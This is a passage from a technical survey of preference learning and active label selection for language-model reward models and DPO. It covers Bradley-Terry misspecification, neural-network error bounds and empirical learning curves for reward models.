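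Their example has three answers, a₁, a₂ and a₃, with true rewards 1, 2 and 0. The original model produces each with probability 1/3. The policy has one parameter, θ, and chooses the answers with probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^−θ and 1, so raising the probability of a₁ always lowers that of a₂. If nearly all labels compare a₁ with a₃, DPO matches that pair's true logit of 1 by setting βθ = 1. This gives a₁ a fitted logit of 2 over a₂, although a₂ is the better answer. The table gives the limits with unlimited labels and β = 1.

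| Pairs labelled | Fitted logit of a₁ over a₂ (true value −1) | Policy's expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0 | 1.00 |
| Almost only a₁ and a₃ | 2.0 | 0.85 |
| All three equally | −0.85 | 1.17 |
| Almost only a₁ and a₂ | −1.0 | 1.20 |

Training on accurate labels can thus leave the policy worse than before. If a developer instead fits an accurate reward model separately and then optimises the same one-parameter policy against it, with the same penalty, the expected reward is 1.42. But an information-seeking rule would choose to label a₁ and a₂ here, because their feature difference is twice as long as the others, and that pair gives DPO its best result in the table.

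Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO, which adds auxiliary variables to the DPO loss so that it can fit rewards the policy cannot represent. In their experiments with language models, AuxDPO matched held-out human preferences more often than DPO did.

### Preferences that no reward can represent

A more flexible reward does not always help. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the logits around any three answers to a prompt must cancel, because each reward appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* measures how badly real preferences violate this. For true logits f, the curl of three answers is

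f(y₁, y₂) + f(y₂, y₃) + f(y₃, y₁),

and the triangle-curl I is the average squared curl over randomly drawn triples. I is zero exactly when some reward reproduces every preference probability.

The main theorem bounds the excess log loss of the best possible reward model. If the class of rewards is flexible enough, the excess is at most I/24. If the true and fitted probabilities all lie between δ and 1 − δ, the excess is at least δ²I/6. (Here δ is a limit on probabilities, not a failure probability.) The lower bound holds for any number of labels and any network size.

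*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) gives an example in which three answers form a cycle, each beating the next with probability 2/3. Each logit is ln 2, so the curl is 3 ln 2, or 2.08. If all three answers are equally common, a random triple contains all of them with probability 2/9, and I is 0.96. The theorem then puts the unavoidable excess loss between 0.018 and 0.040. The exact value is 0.038, which a model reaches by giving all three answers the same reward.

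Preferences can have a non-zero curl without forming a cycle. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each with a logit of 1. The order is consistent, but rewards that fit the first two pairs imply a logit of 2 for A over C.

For a finite dataset, the same paper adds estimation error and network approximation error to I/24. With scores between −1 and 1 and 95% confidence, one of the estimation terms is 5.8/√n, which falls below the cycle's 0.040 at about 21,000 labels. Nobody can yet make this comparison for an ordinary preference dataset, because the paper leaves estimating the triangle-curl from data to future work.

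Dong and colleagues divide the excess loss differently. One part comes from features that do not distinguish some answers from others. The other part, the agreement cost, comes from conflicting preferences that no reward can reconcile. They argue that richer features shrink the first part but enlarge the second by exposing more preference cycles. On joke ratings, sushi rankings and chatbot comparisons, the first part fell and the second rose as they added feature dimensions, and the total was often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions.

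Adding features cannot raise the lowest achievable total, because the model need not use them. In the three-answer cycle, that total is 0.038 whether or not the features distinguish y₁ from y₃, and only its division between the two parts changes. The intermediate minimum must therefore come from how the experimenters fitted the model or estimated the loss.

Developers can also construct data that satisfy the Bradley-Terry model. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* shows that the model holds exactly if the preferred and rejected answers to each prompt are drawn independently from two sources, one good and one bad. The reward is then the log-ratio of the two sources' probabilities for an answer. This reward distinguishes the good source from the bad one, but it reflects human preferences only as far as the two sources do.

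### Labellers who differ

Suppose two equally large groups compare the same two answers. The first group prefers the first answer 95% of the time (a logit of 3), and the second group prefers it 27% of the time (a logit of −1). The pooled share is 61%, a logit of 0.45, while the mean of the two logits is 1. They differ because pooling averages probabilities, and a probability hardly changes as a strong preference becomes stronger.

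Pooling can even reverse the order of two responses. If a third of labellers have a logit of 5 and the rest have −2, the mean logit is 0.33 but the pooled logit is −0.36. It isn't obvious which figure a developer should want, because labels don't determine the scale of each group's rewards.

Pooled labels can also violate the Bradley-Terry model even when each group obeys it. If the two groups again have logits of 3 and −1, this time between the second answer and a third, their logits between the first and third are 6 and −2. The pooled logits are 0.45 for each of the first two pairs and 0.23 for the first and third answers, but a single reward that fits the first two pairs requires 0.90 for the first and third.

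The pooled preferences of three labellers can form a cycle. If the labellers rank three answers ABC, BCA and CAB, as in the example of Dong and colleagues, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each in two thirds of the labels. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that a reward can reproduce the order of the pooled preferences only if they contain no such cycles.

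Pairwise labels alone may not be enough to identify the groups. A 61% share could come from the two groups above or from one group with a logit of 0.45. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a result by Qin and colleagues that no finite dataset of pairwise labels can identify the mix of labeller types. Identifying it requires rankings of at least three answers.

### How far human preferences depart from Bradley-Terry

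The largest test uses 1.8 million Chatbot Arena votes on 129 language models. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) asked whether one score per model predicts votes between closely related models. They multiplied the difference between two models' scores by a factor k, which they set to 1 for unrelated models and estimated for related ones.

| Relationship | Estimated k | 95% interval |
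|---|---|---|
| Versions of one model | 1.37 | 1.20 to 1.76 |
| Sizes within one generation | 1.26 | 1.14 to 1.34 |
| Other models from one lab | 1.12 | 1.01 to 1.19 |

A k of 1.37 turns a predicted 70% into 76%. For example, Llama 3 70B beat Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of 7,797 votes that weren't ties, while their results against shared opponents implied 60.3%, a difference of 0.19 in logits. Bakshi and colleagues explain the pattern with an old idea from choice theory, that people compare near-copies on the few details that differ, so taste adds less noise. The estimate of k for versions drops to 1.21 when all ties are counted.

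This departure barely changes the order of the leaderboard. Bakshi and colleagues caution that it also doesn't show how well a reward model fits, because the Arena scores a model across all prompts, while a reward model scores one answer to one prompt. Still, preference datasets often pair two answers from the same model, which are also near-copies.

Makur and Singh also tested whether Arena votes fit the Bradley-Terry model, using groups of 5 to 21 language models. They split the votes at random many times and compared each result with a threshold that 5% of simulated Bradley-Terry datasets exceed. About 10% of the splits exceeded it for small groups, and about 60% did for 21 models. They kept track of which answer appeared first, so a bias towards the first answer also counts as a departure from the model.

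Cycle counts are harder to interpret, because random choice alone produces cycles. If three answers have rewards 0, 1 and 2, a labeller who follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly will produce a cycle 12.7% of the time. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports cycles for AI judges, not people, in 4.7% of GPT-4o's judgements of answer triples, 12.2% of Llama-4's and 15.3% of Gemini-2.5's.

Under Bradley-Terry and similar models, if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A must beat C at least as often as A beats B and at least as often as B beats C. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) found that language models violated this condition more than noise could explain in nearly every test. The pooled groups in the previous example also violate it, but the study did not test human labellers.

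### Correcting for the choice of comparisons

Importance weighting removes the dependence on which comparisons an algorithm selects. It multiplies each label's loss by the comparison's frequency in use divided by its probability of selection. *Importance Weighted Active Learning* (2008) proves finite-sample bounds on the number of labels for one such method. It also notes that earlier work by Bach had shown consistency only for a correct model or for selection that ignores previous labels.

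In the line example, suppose users meet both comparisons equally often, and the algorithm picks z = 2 with probability 0.9. Labels at z = 2 then get a weight of 0.56 and those at z = 1 a weight of 5, which returns the limit to 0.61. The large weights add variance, as *On the reusability of samples in active learning* (2022) also describes. The weighted estimate needs 46% more labels than random sampling for the same standard error. With the best selection probability for z = 2, about 0.66, it needs only 10% fewer labels than random sampling.

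Weighting also requires every relevant comparison to have some chance of selection. APO, ADPO and the greedy rule of Zhao and Jun always take the comparison with the highest score, so an analyst would have to randomise their choices first. The correction may not suit neural networks, because *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (2021) found that selection bias hurts linear regression but can help networks with many parameters and little data.

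A simpler approach is to reserve some labels for randomly drawn comparisons. If half the labels in the example are random and the other half are all at z = 2, the slope converges to 0.54, so this removes only part of the bias. The random labels can also reveal the model's misfit, which labels at z = 2 alone cannot. With 100 random labels at z = 1, the observed share of wins has a standard error of 4 percentage points and the model's prediction is 10 points too low, so an analyst would probably notice.

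### Changing the model

On held-out Arena votes, plain scores put the odds between related models about 9% too close to even, and a correction with four to six parameters roughly halved this error. But Bakshi and colleagues could not establish that the fitted correction improved the head-to-head odds for newly released models.

Other models allow cycles. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) models preferences with one component for general quality and another for cyclic differences in style. On the Arena data, Bakshi and colleagues found that models of cyclic preferences hardly improved predictions of held-out votes, so cycles seem to matter little when averaging over prompts. They could still matter among answers to a single prompt.

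Another option is to model the labellers. Liu, Shi and Sun (2024), in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, choose the comparison and the labeller together. They give each labeller a reliability b for each topic, and set the logit to b·zᵀθ. The information in a label becomes

b² σ′(b·zᵀθ) z zᵀ,

and the algorithm picks the comparison and labeller that most increase the determinant of the information matrix. The most reliable labeller is not always the best choice. If zᵀθ = 3, a labeller with b = 1 provides 4.6 times as much information as one with b = 2, whose answer is nearly certain.

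Liu and colleagues prove that their estimator achieves the D-optimal criterion asymptotically and that the policy error falls as 1/√n, up to logarithmic factors. Their main theory assumes the reliabilities are known, but in practice Liu and colleagues estimate them from earlier labels, as they did with the PRISM dataset.

However, all labellers in this model share one θ and no reliability is negative, so the labellers must agree on which answer is better. The model cannot represent the groups with logits of 3 and −1. At best it can give one group a reliability of zero, which treats that group's preferences as noise. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that the reward estimate will be biased if the fixed features cannot express people's preferences.

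### When the best approximation is good enough

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a large preference dataset and the reward models trained on it. It treats human preferences as partly cyclic and uses Bradley-Terry as a smooth approximation. Its pipeline corrects or down-weights labels that form cycles contradicting a reference reward model. This makes the data easier to fit but may also remove real disagreement between labellers.

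The approximation is easiest to defend when estimation error is larger than the error from the model's misfit. With 4,096 features and evenly matched comparisons, large-sample theory gives a root-mean-square logit error of about 0.4 at 100,000 labels. The error falls to 0.19, the size of the Llama 3 discrepancy, only at about 460,000 labels. With fewer labels, a developer would gain more on average from collecting more of them than from removing a misfit of this size. Errors can be much larger than average on comparisons that an active rule seldom selects, as at z = 1 in the line example.

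## Neural networks in place of linear rewards

Training the whole network instead of only its last layer can also reduce misfit, but the linear guarantees don't cover this case. Training changes the feature difference z of every comparison, so no fixed information matrix describes what the labels have determined. The loss is also not convex, so training may not find the maximum likelihood estimate.

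Researchers have extended the theory to neural networks by freezing all but the last layer, assuming a network so wide that training hardly changes its features, or counting the reward functions a network can express.

### Freezing all but the last layer

If φ is a frozen pre-trained language model with its last layer removed, as Das et al. suggest, the linear bounds hold, apart from any error that arises because the true reward isn't exactly linear in φ. The bounds no longer apply if a developer trains φ on the preference labels and then treats it as fixed.

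Suppose labellers choose at random in 100 comparisons, and the network can form 10,000 unrelated features, each equal to 1 or −1 on every comparison. A typical feature agrees with about 50 of the labels, but the best one agrees with about 69. A logistic fit on that feature gives a weight of 0.80 with a standard error of 0.22, so the 95% interval runs from 0.38 to 1.22. The interval excludes the true weight, which is zero, because the standard error formula doesn't account for selecting the best feature from 10,000.

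Frozen features can also cause active selection to skip useful comparisons. If two answers have the same frozen features, their comparison has z = 0 and therefore zero leverage. A rule based on leverage will never select that comparison for labeling, even if further training would enable the network to distinguish the answers.

A developer can restore the guarantee by splitting the labels into two parts. The first part trains the whole network, and the second refits the last layer with everything else frozen. The linear bounds apply to the refitted layer, with n counting only the labels in the second part. They limit the distance between the refitted reward and the best reward the learned features can express, but they don't measure how good those features are.

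### Networks wide enough to behave linearly

Close to its starting weights θ₀, a network's reward is approximately linear in the change of its weights:

r_θ(x, y) ≈ r_θ₀(x, y) + ∇r_θ₀(x, y)ᵀ(θ − θ₀).

The gradient ∇r, which measures how the reward changes with each weight, acts as a feature vector. The linear approximation is good as long as training moves each weight only slightly, and each weight needs to move less in a wider network. For example, suppose a toy network's output is the sum of m products ab, divided by √m, with every weight starting at 1 or −1. Raising the output by 1 through gradient descent moves each weight by 0.05 if m = 100, and by 0.005 if m = 10,000. The gradient's entries therefore change by 5% and 0.5%. In the limit of infinite width, the gradients stay constant, and the matrix of their inner products is called the neural tangent kernel.

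Verma, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Dueling Bandits*, used this idea to bound the error of a network trained on comparisons, and *ActiveDPO* restates their result for prompts and answers. Let φ now be the difference between two answers' gradients, divided by √m, where m is the width of the network. Let V = (λ/γ)I + Σ φᵢφᵢᵀ over the labelled comparisons. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error in the reward difference of every comparison is at most

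ν √(φᵀV⁻¹φ) + ε.

The first term is the linear bound for adaptive selection, with gradients as features. Apart from a term for the regulariser, ν is of order √(d̃ + ln(1/δ))/γ, where

d̃ = ln det(I + (γ/λ) Σ φᵢφᵢᵀ)

is the effective dimension. It replaces the number of features, which here equals the number of weights and would make the bound useless. The second term, ε, covers the network's departure from linearity.

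The theorem requires the following conditions:

- The labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, and the true reward lies between −1 and 1. Logits then stay within 2 of zero, so γ = 0.105. (*ActiveDPO* prints the smallest value of σ, 0.119, where the proof needs σ′.)
- The network is fully connected, and training penalises movement away from θ₀.
- The kernel matrix is positive definite, which means that no input's gradient is a combination of the others. A wide network can then fit any rewards on those inputs.
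- Every input is a vector of length 1 whose second half repeats its first half. A suitable random start then gives every input a reward of zero. DPO meets the purpose of this condition in another way, because its implicit reward is zero while the policy equals the reference model.
- The width exceeds an unspecified polynomial in n, the depth, 1/γ, 1/λ, ln(1/δ) and the inverse of the kernel matrix's smallest eigenvalue.

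No existing language model is close to the required width. LLaMA 7B, for example, has a width of 4,096. Part of ε is a constant times n^(4/3) √(ln m) / m^(1/6), multiplied by powers of the depth and of 1/λ, where n is the number of labels and m is the width. Even if we set the constant, the depth and λ to 1, the width must exceed 10³⁵ to keep this part below 0.1 with 1,000 labels.

The assumption also keeps the network's features, one for each weight, as they were at the start of training. The theorem therefore doesn't describe a network that learns new features from preference labels, although this ability is what makes trained networks attractive.

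### Neural-ADB and a direction that no label can reveal

Verma, Lin and colleagues (2025) turned the bound into an active method, Neural-ADB, in *Active Human Feedback Collection via Neural Contextual Dueling Bandits*. They state that the reward lost on the worst prompt falls as √(d̃/n), which would improve on the d/√n rate in the linear theory for adaptive selection.

The improvement depends on the assumption that the labelled comparisons cover every direction in the space of gradients. The networks use ReLU units, which output max(0, t), and have no bias terms, so they can't satisfy this assumption. In the smallest example, r(x) = b·max(0, ax), doubling a and halving b leaves every reward unchanged. At a = b = 1 the gradient is (x, x) for every positive x, so no comparison gives information about the direction (1, −1). Larger networks have the same symmetry between consecutive layers.

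Without the assumption, the sum-of-leverages argument still applies to the regularised matrix V, but it gives a rate of d̃/√n. The tests of Neural-ADB used synthetic data and networks of width 50. At that width, the part of ε calculated above exceeds 1 after a single label.

### ActiveDPO

Neural-ADB estimates rewards with a separate network. ActiveDPO (ICLR 2026) instead uses gradients from the language model that DPO is training. In each round, the current model writes new answers to a random set of prompts. The algorithm selects the comparison with the largest φᵀV⁻¹φ, adds it to V, and repeats until the batch is full. Labellers then judge the batch, and DPO updates the model. Because V changes within a batch, selecting one comparison lowers the scores of its near-duplicates, which does not happen in the practical version of APO. The rule has no curvature weight, so earlier labels affect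 the selection only through the model's current gradients and answers.

The theorem does not cover transformers, which are not fully connected networks. *ActiveDPO* cites a 2020 proof by Greg Yang that a transformer's kernel also stays constant during training in the infinite-width limit. But the argument also requires the trained model's predictions to converge to the Gaussian process defined by this kernel. Nobody has proved this for transformers, and *ActiveDPO* acknowledges it as the main theoretical gap. The paper also cites proofs that large transformers can imitate bandit algorithms. Those results concern what a transformer can compute from a history in its input, so they provide little information about how accurately training on labels estimates a reward.

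The implementation departs from the theorem in further ways, mostly to save memory. For a model with 7 billion weights, V would have 4.9 × 10¹⁹ entries. ActiveDPO therefore uses LoRA, which freezes the weights and trains small low-rank matrices added to them. This cuts the gradient to 1–2% of its full size. A random projection then reduces each gradient to 8,192 numbers, so V has 67 million entries. The projection changes the inner product of two unit vectors by about 0.01. In tests, using fewer than 8,192 dimensions worsened the results, and using more did not improve them.

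ActiveDPO also scales every gradient to length 1 to keep answer length from driving the selection. *ActiveDPO* is inconsistent about the direction of this bias, attributing larger gradients to short texts in one passage and to long answers in another. Scaling improved results on the WebGPT dataset and made little difference on TLDR. But it also makes the selection rule match the theorem less closely, because a larger feature difference reduces uncertainty faster when curvature is equal, and scaling can hide differences in size.

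The experiments trained Llama-2-7B, Gemma-2B and Qwen3-4B to summarise Reddit posts (TLDR) and to answer questions at length (WebGPT). In each round, a model wrote three answers to each of 1,000 prompts, giving 3,000 comparisons, from which each method chose 50. The baselines were random selection, APO, and Muldrew and colleagues' reward-gap rule. ActiveDPO generally produced the highest average reward, although in one setting the methods had similar rewards by the last round. The reward-gap rule did well on Gemma but fell below random selection on Llama-2.

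A reward model trained on human preferences supplied the labels, so these results don't measure how many human labels the method saves. The same model scored the final answers, on 100 prompts per task, and a policy could score well by matching its errors. Some of ActiveDPO's lead over APO may also come from having better answers to compare, because ActiveDPO used answers from the improving model while APO chose among the original ones.

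Another test supports choosing labels to suit the model being trained. The experimenters fine-tuned Gemma-2B on two disjoint datasets, then trained both versions with DPO on each of three preference datasets. One preference dataset gave the best win rate for one version and the worst for the other. A selection rule that ignores the model being trained can't account for this difference.

### Counting the functions in a class

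Bounds for general function classes don't require the network to be nearly linear. They assume that the true reward is one of N candidate functions and that training finds the candidate with the highest likelihood. For rewards between 0 and 1, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, state that with probability at least 1 − δ,

Σ (error in the reward difference of comparison i)² ≤ 2e ln(N/δ),

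where the sum runs over the n labelled comparisons. A wrong candidate can win only if the labels happen to favour it over the truth. This becomes less likely with every comparison on which the two functions disagree. Allowing for all N candidates at once adds ln N, which takes the place of the number of features d.

The published constant, 2e ≈ 5.4, is too small. Suppose two candidates assign reward differences of 0.5 and −0.5 to the same comparison. Maximum likelihood then selects the candidate that agrees with the majority of the labels. With 21 labels and δ = 0.05, the lemma implies that the wrong candidate is selected at most 5% of the time, but the majority is wrong 12% of the time. The proof fails to square its bound on the sigmoid's slope when it converts errors in probability into errors in reward, and it omits a factor of two in an earlier step.

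Replacing 2e with 8/γ (about 41) repairs the lemma. For any wrong candidate function, the probability that its likelihood matches or exceeds that of the true function is at most exp(−(γ/8) × the sum of squared differences between the two functions). This can be proved with the same kind of supermartingale as the self-normalized noise bound, so the repaired lemma holds for comparisons chosen by any rule.

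We can apply the lemma to a language model with 3 billion 16-bit weights by counting every setting of the weights as a candidate. There are 2^(48 billion) settings, so ln N is about 3.3 × 10¹⁰. Reward differences lie between −1 and 1, so no squared error can exceed 4.

| What training adjusts | Weights | ln N | Labels until the corrected bound stops being vacuous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 4,096 | 45,000 | 460,000 |
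| Low-rank adapter, 1% of the model's size | 30 million | 330 million | 3.4 billion |
| Whole model | 3 billion | 33 billion | 340 billion |

With the published constant, the figure for the whole model is 45 billion.

Counting is not very wasteful for a linear model. For the last layer, the corrected lemma guarantees a root-mean-square error of 0.4 with about 12 million labels, while the ellipsoid of Lee and colleagues needs 4.8 million. Counting is more wasteful for a large network, which has far more weight settings than meaningfully different reward functions. Many settings give identical rewards, as in the example with a and b, and training from a pre-trained start will never reach most of the others.

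### From labelled comparisons to the rest of the pool

The lemma limits the error only on labelled comparisons. To extend it to new comparisons, researchers replace leverage with a measure of disagreement. They look for two candidate functions that nearly agree on the labelled comparisons but disagree on the new one. If such a pair exists, the labels do little to determine the prediction for the new comparison.

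The eluder dimension is the length of the longest sequence of comparisons in which each answer can still surprise someone who knows all the earlier answers. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023) describes it as the number of mistakes needed, in the worst case, to identify an unknown function. For linear rewards it is about d, up to logarithmic factors.

Das et al. propose APO-Gen, a version of APO for general reward classes and for preference models other than Bradley-Terry. Its error bound combines the eluder dimension with the covering number. The covering number is the number of functions needed to approximate every function in the class, and it replaces the class size N when the class is infinite. For linear rewards, the bound is of order d/(γ√n), up to logarithmic factors. The bound for APO has √γ in place of γ, which makes it about 12 times smaller if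 logits can reach 5.

For neural networks, the eluder dimension can be very large. A single ReLU unit that computes max(0, wᵀx − ½), with w and x of length 1, is zero on every input at least 60° away from w. In 100 dimensions, more than a million inputs can all be at least 60° apart. The unit may be active on any one of them and zero on all the others, so seeing zeros on some of them doesn't determine its output on the next. The general theorem has to cover this worst case, though a real pool of inputs may be much easier.

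For a dataset that already exists, Wu and colleagues avoid the eluder dimension by assuming that the data cover the reference model's answers. Like Han and colleagues, they bound the shortfall in DPO's objective. The number of labels needed for a shortfall of ε is proportional to ln(N/δ)/ε, so the shortfall shrinks as 1/n. The proof relies on the objective's penalty of strength β, which keeps each answer's probability within a factor of e^(1/β) of its probability under the reference model.

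The bound grows rapidly as the penalty weakens, because it contains the factor (6/β)e^(2/β + 1), which is about 120 at β = 1 and 79 billion at β = 0.1. This growth resembles the exponential delay in Li and Yan's example of failed exploration.

Wu and colleagues also prove a guarantee for collecting labels during training, and this guarantee does involve the eluder dimension. Their algorithm draws one answer from the current policy and one from the reference model, without a bonus for uncertain answers. In small linear simulations, it did almost as well as methods with such a bonus.

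### Excess risk for ReLU networks

*Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* gives a finite-sample bound on the excess log loss of ReLU networks trained on randomly drawn comparisons. Besides the triangle-curl term, the bound has a term for the network's limited size and terms for the limited number of labels.

If the target score changes at a bounded rate, the size term is proportional to (width × depth)^(−4/d), where d is the number of coordinates that describe a prompt and an answer. Reducing this term tenfold requires multiplying width × depth by 100,000 when d is 20, and by 10¹⁰²⁴ when d is 4,096.

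The main label term is eight times the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well networks of the chosen size can match random signs. A model that gives both responses in every comparison a probability of one half has an excess log loss of at most 0.69, so the bound is useful only if this complexity is below 0.087. For scores between −1 and 1 and a network with 3 billion weights, counting the possible weight settings guarantees a complexity this low only with at least about 9 trillion labels. This is more than the 340 billion labels above, partly because this term falls as 1/√n, while the lemma's bound on the mean squared error falls as 1/n.

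The excess log loss also limits ordering mistakes, because the model's accuracy is at most √(2 × excess log loss) below the best possible accuracy. An excess of 0.00125 or less therefore guarantees a shortfall of at most 5 percentage points.

The theorem doesn't specify how width and depth should grow with n, so it gives no overall rate of convergence. A classical result in statistics is that if a function of d coordinates is known only to change at a bounded rate, no estimator can guarantee a squared error that falls faster than n^(−2/(2+d)). At that rate, halving the squared error with 20 coordinates takes about 2,000 times as many labels. Luo and colleagues' bounds on lost reward depend on this squared error, so they also shrink slowly unless the true reward has a simpler structure, such as dependence on only a few combinations of the coordinates.

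### Effective dimension

The effective dimension d̃ is the best prospect for a tighter bound because it depends on how varied the labelled comparisons are rather than the number of weights in the network. The table shows three hypothetical sets of 10,000 comparisons, each with gradient differences of length 1. It assumes logits of at most 1, δ = 0.05 and λ = γ, and omits the regularisation and finite-width terms. The last column also assumes that the algorithm always labels the comparison with the largest leverage.

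| How the gradient differences are spread | Effective dimension | Bound on root-mean-square logit error | Bound for the worst comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at right angles | 6,931 | 2.1 | 212 |
| Unevenly, with the k-th largest eigenvalue proportional to 1/k² | 238 | 0.40 | 8.7 |
| Evenly over 20 directions | 124 | 0.29 | 4.6 |

The largest possible error is 2, so the guarantee on the average error is informative in the last two rows, which use far fewer labels than the network has weights. The guarantee for the worst comparison is not informative in any row.

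More labels don't always fix this, because the effective dimension d̃ can grow with n. In the second row it grows roughly as √n. With 40,000 labels, the bound on the root-mean-square error falls to 0.28, but the bound for the worst comparison stays at 8.7 because it is proportional to d̃/√n. The latter bound falls only if the eigenvalues shrink faster than 1/k². A larger λ lowers the effective dimension, but it also pulls the estimate towards the starting model, which increases the regularisation term omitted from the table.

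A developer can calculate d̃ before collecting any labels, since it requires only the gradients at the starting weights. *ActiveDPO* computes such gradients but does not report their effective dimension. It finds that 8,192 projected dimensions are enough, but this does not determine d̃, because a random projection roughly preserves the inner products among 3,000 vectors even if they all point in different directions. A developer could use the eigenvalues of the projected gradients to see which row of the table a real reward model resembles. The resulting bound would still apply only while training leaves those gradients nearly unchanged.

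## Measured error as labels accumulate in language models

Because the true logits of human preferences are unknown, experimenters report accuracy or log loss on held-out comparisons, or judge the answers a fitted reward model selects. These measurements show whether more labels help, but they can't be compared directly with a bound on logit error.

### What held-out accuracy measures

Suppose every test comparison has a true logit of 1. The better answer wins 73% of the time, so even the true rewards predict only 73% of the labels. All four models in the table reach this accuracy.

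| Fitted logit | Accuracy | Log loss | Logit error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 73% | 0.671 | 0.9 |
| 1.0 | 73% | 0.582 | 0 |
| 1.4 | 73% | 0.597 | 0.4 |
| 5.0 | 73% | 1.351 | 4.0 |

Accuracy depends only on the sign of the fitted logit. Log loss also depends on the logit's size, but the lowest possible log loss (0.582 here) depends on how inconsistent the labellers are, which experimenters rarely know. A logit error of 0.4 adds only 0.015 to that minimum. With 3,000 test labels, the standard error of the log loss is 0.008, so a logit error of this size would be hard to detect even for someone who knew the minimum.

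Both measures are averages over the test set, so they can also be low despite large errors on a few poorly covered comparisons. In some experiments, the labels come from another model and always favor the answer that model scores higher. The true logits are then infinite, so the logit error is not finite.

### Learning curves up to 15 million comparisons

The longest learning curves come from votes on internet forums. *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5 models of three sizes on up to 15 million pairs of StackExchange answers, counting the answer with more net votes as preferred. It used each pair once and tracked log loss on three kinds of test.

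| Test | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion | 72 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial (one answer has a planted flaw or is off topic) | Falls | Falls | Falls |
| Objective (one answer is verifiably correct) | No improvement | Falls slightly on two tests, rises on some harder ones | Falls on all six |
| Subjective (people or GPT-4 chose) | No steady fall | No steady fall | No steady fall |

Wang and colleagues describe the declines as power laws but give no exponents alongside the curves. Loss can fall towards zero on the adversarial and objective tests because one answer is clearly better. On subjective tests, the labellers' inconsistency keeps the minimum loss above zero. That could explain a plateau but not the rise in some subjective losses. The rise suggests that StackExchange voters and the test's labellers prefer different things, in which case training on more votes makes the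 model match the voters rather than the labellers.

The effect of more labels depended on answer length. On held-out forum pairs in which the longer answer had won, accuracy reached 82% very early and then stayed about level. Where the shorter answer had won, accuracy started at 57% and rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of labels. The models relied less on length as training continued, but some of the subjective tests favour long answers.

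The best number of labels depends on the judge. Wang and colleagues used the 72-billion-parameter model to pick the best of 256 answers to each question. Scores on Alpaca Eval peaked after 0.6 million pairs, while scores on Arena Hard, whose judge is told to value concision, improved until about 10 million.

They also trained reward models on three smaller datasets, without the forum votes. The table gives accuracy after an adjustment for style.

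| Training data | Human votes, 7B model | Human votes, 72B model | Correct maths answers, 7B model | Correct maths answers, 72B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, 7,000 pairs | 63.3% | 64.8% | 71.0% | 69.9% |
| UltraFeedback, 100,000 pairs | 63.2% | 65.1% | 71.8% | 72.8% |
| RLHFlow, 800,000 pairs | 66.2% | 68.1% | 79.0% | 79.4% |

An error that falls as 1/√n would shrink by a factor of eleven between the first row and the last. Accuracy on human votes rose by only about three points, but this doesn't contradict the 1/√n rate, because the highest accuracy achievable on these votes is unknown. The datasets also differ in their prompts and labellers, so the rows don't form a single learning curve.

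The source of the labels can matter more than their number. A 7-billion-parameter model predicted 62.8% of human votes after training on 800,000 pairs from StackExchange, but only 55.1% after training on the same number from Reddit. *Skywork-Reward-V2* similarly found that a reward model trained on nearly all the popular open preference datasets combined did no better than one trained on a curated mixture.

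Fitted exponents are easier to find for quantities other than the number of labels. For example, *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) fits power laws to validation loss as model size and computation grow, assuming that data are plentiful. Those curves don't show how much an extra label reduces error.

### Reward gained as labels accumulate

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, measured something closer to policy error. A 70-billion-parameter reward model labelled the comparisons, and its scores counted as the true rewards. They trained Qwen3 reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. Each trained model then picked the best of N answers to 128 new prompts, for N up to 8,192. Each model's result is its largest average gain in true reward at any N.

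Aouad and colleagues predicted that this gain would grow as √(ln n). In their simplified model, the rewards of different answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation s. The n labels involve at most 2n answers, of which a fraction p are relevant to a given prompt. The best relevant answer is on average at most s√(2 ln(1 + 2pn)) above the mean reward, which limits the gain under any selection or fitting method.

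For the smallest model, a straight line in √(ln n) fitted the gains with an R² of 0.992. A line in ln n fitted nearly the same (0.990), while lines in √n (0.803) and n (0.571) fitted worse. For the 4-billion-parameter model, √(ln n) fitted significantly better than ln n. Drawing labels at random from the Bradley-Terry model changed 33.6% of them, but the gains still followed a similar curve.

This growth is slower than the linear theory suggests. If the gap between the gain and a fixed ceiling shrank in proportion to 1/√n, 79% of the rise between 600 and 300,000 labels would occur by 10,000 labels. On the fitted curve, only about half of the rise occurs by then. But a ceiling must exist, because choosing among at most 8,192 answers with normally distributed rewards can't gain more than about 4 standard deviations on average. Aouad and colleagues compared only curves that grow without limit,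 so a curve that slowly approaches a ceiling might fit equally well.

The experiment also added prompts as it added labels. Each prompt had 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest covered 1,000. Part of the gain probably came from training on more kinds of prompt, and the same number of labels spread over more prompts might give a different curve.

### From early heuristics to a null result

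Later work on active selection in language models builds on two papers from 2024. Muldrew et al. proposed a rule for DPO that first picks the prompts on which the model's answers are most uncertain, then the pairs with the largest predicted reward gaps. Dwaracherla et al. used estimates of reward uncertainty to choose comparisons for a reward model, while the language model that wrote the answers stayed fixed. Later studies added online training, in which the answers come from the model being trained, and tested the rules on newer models.

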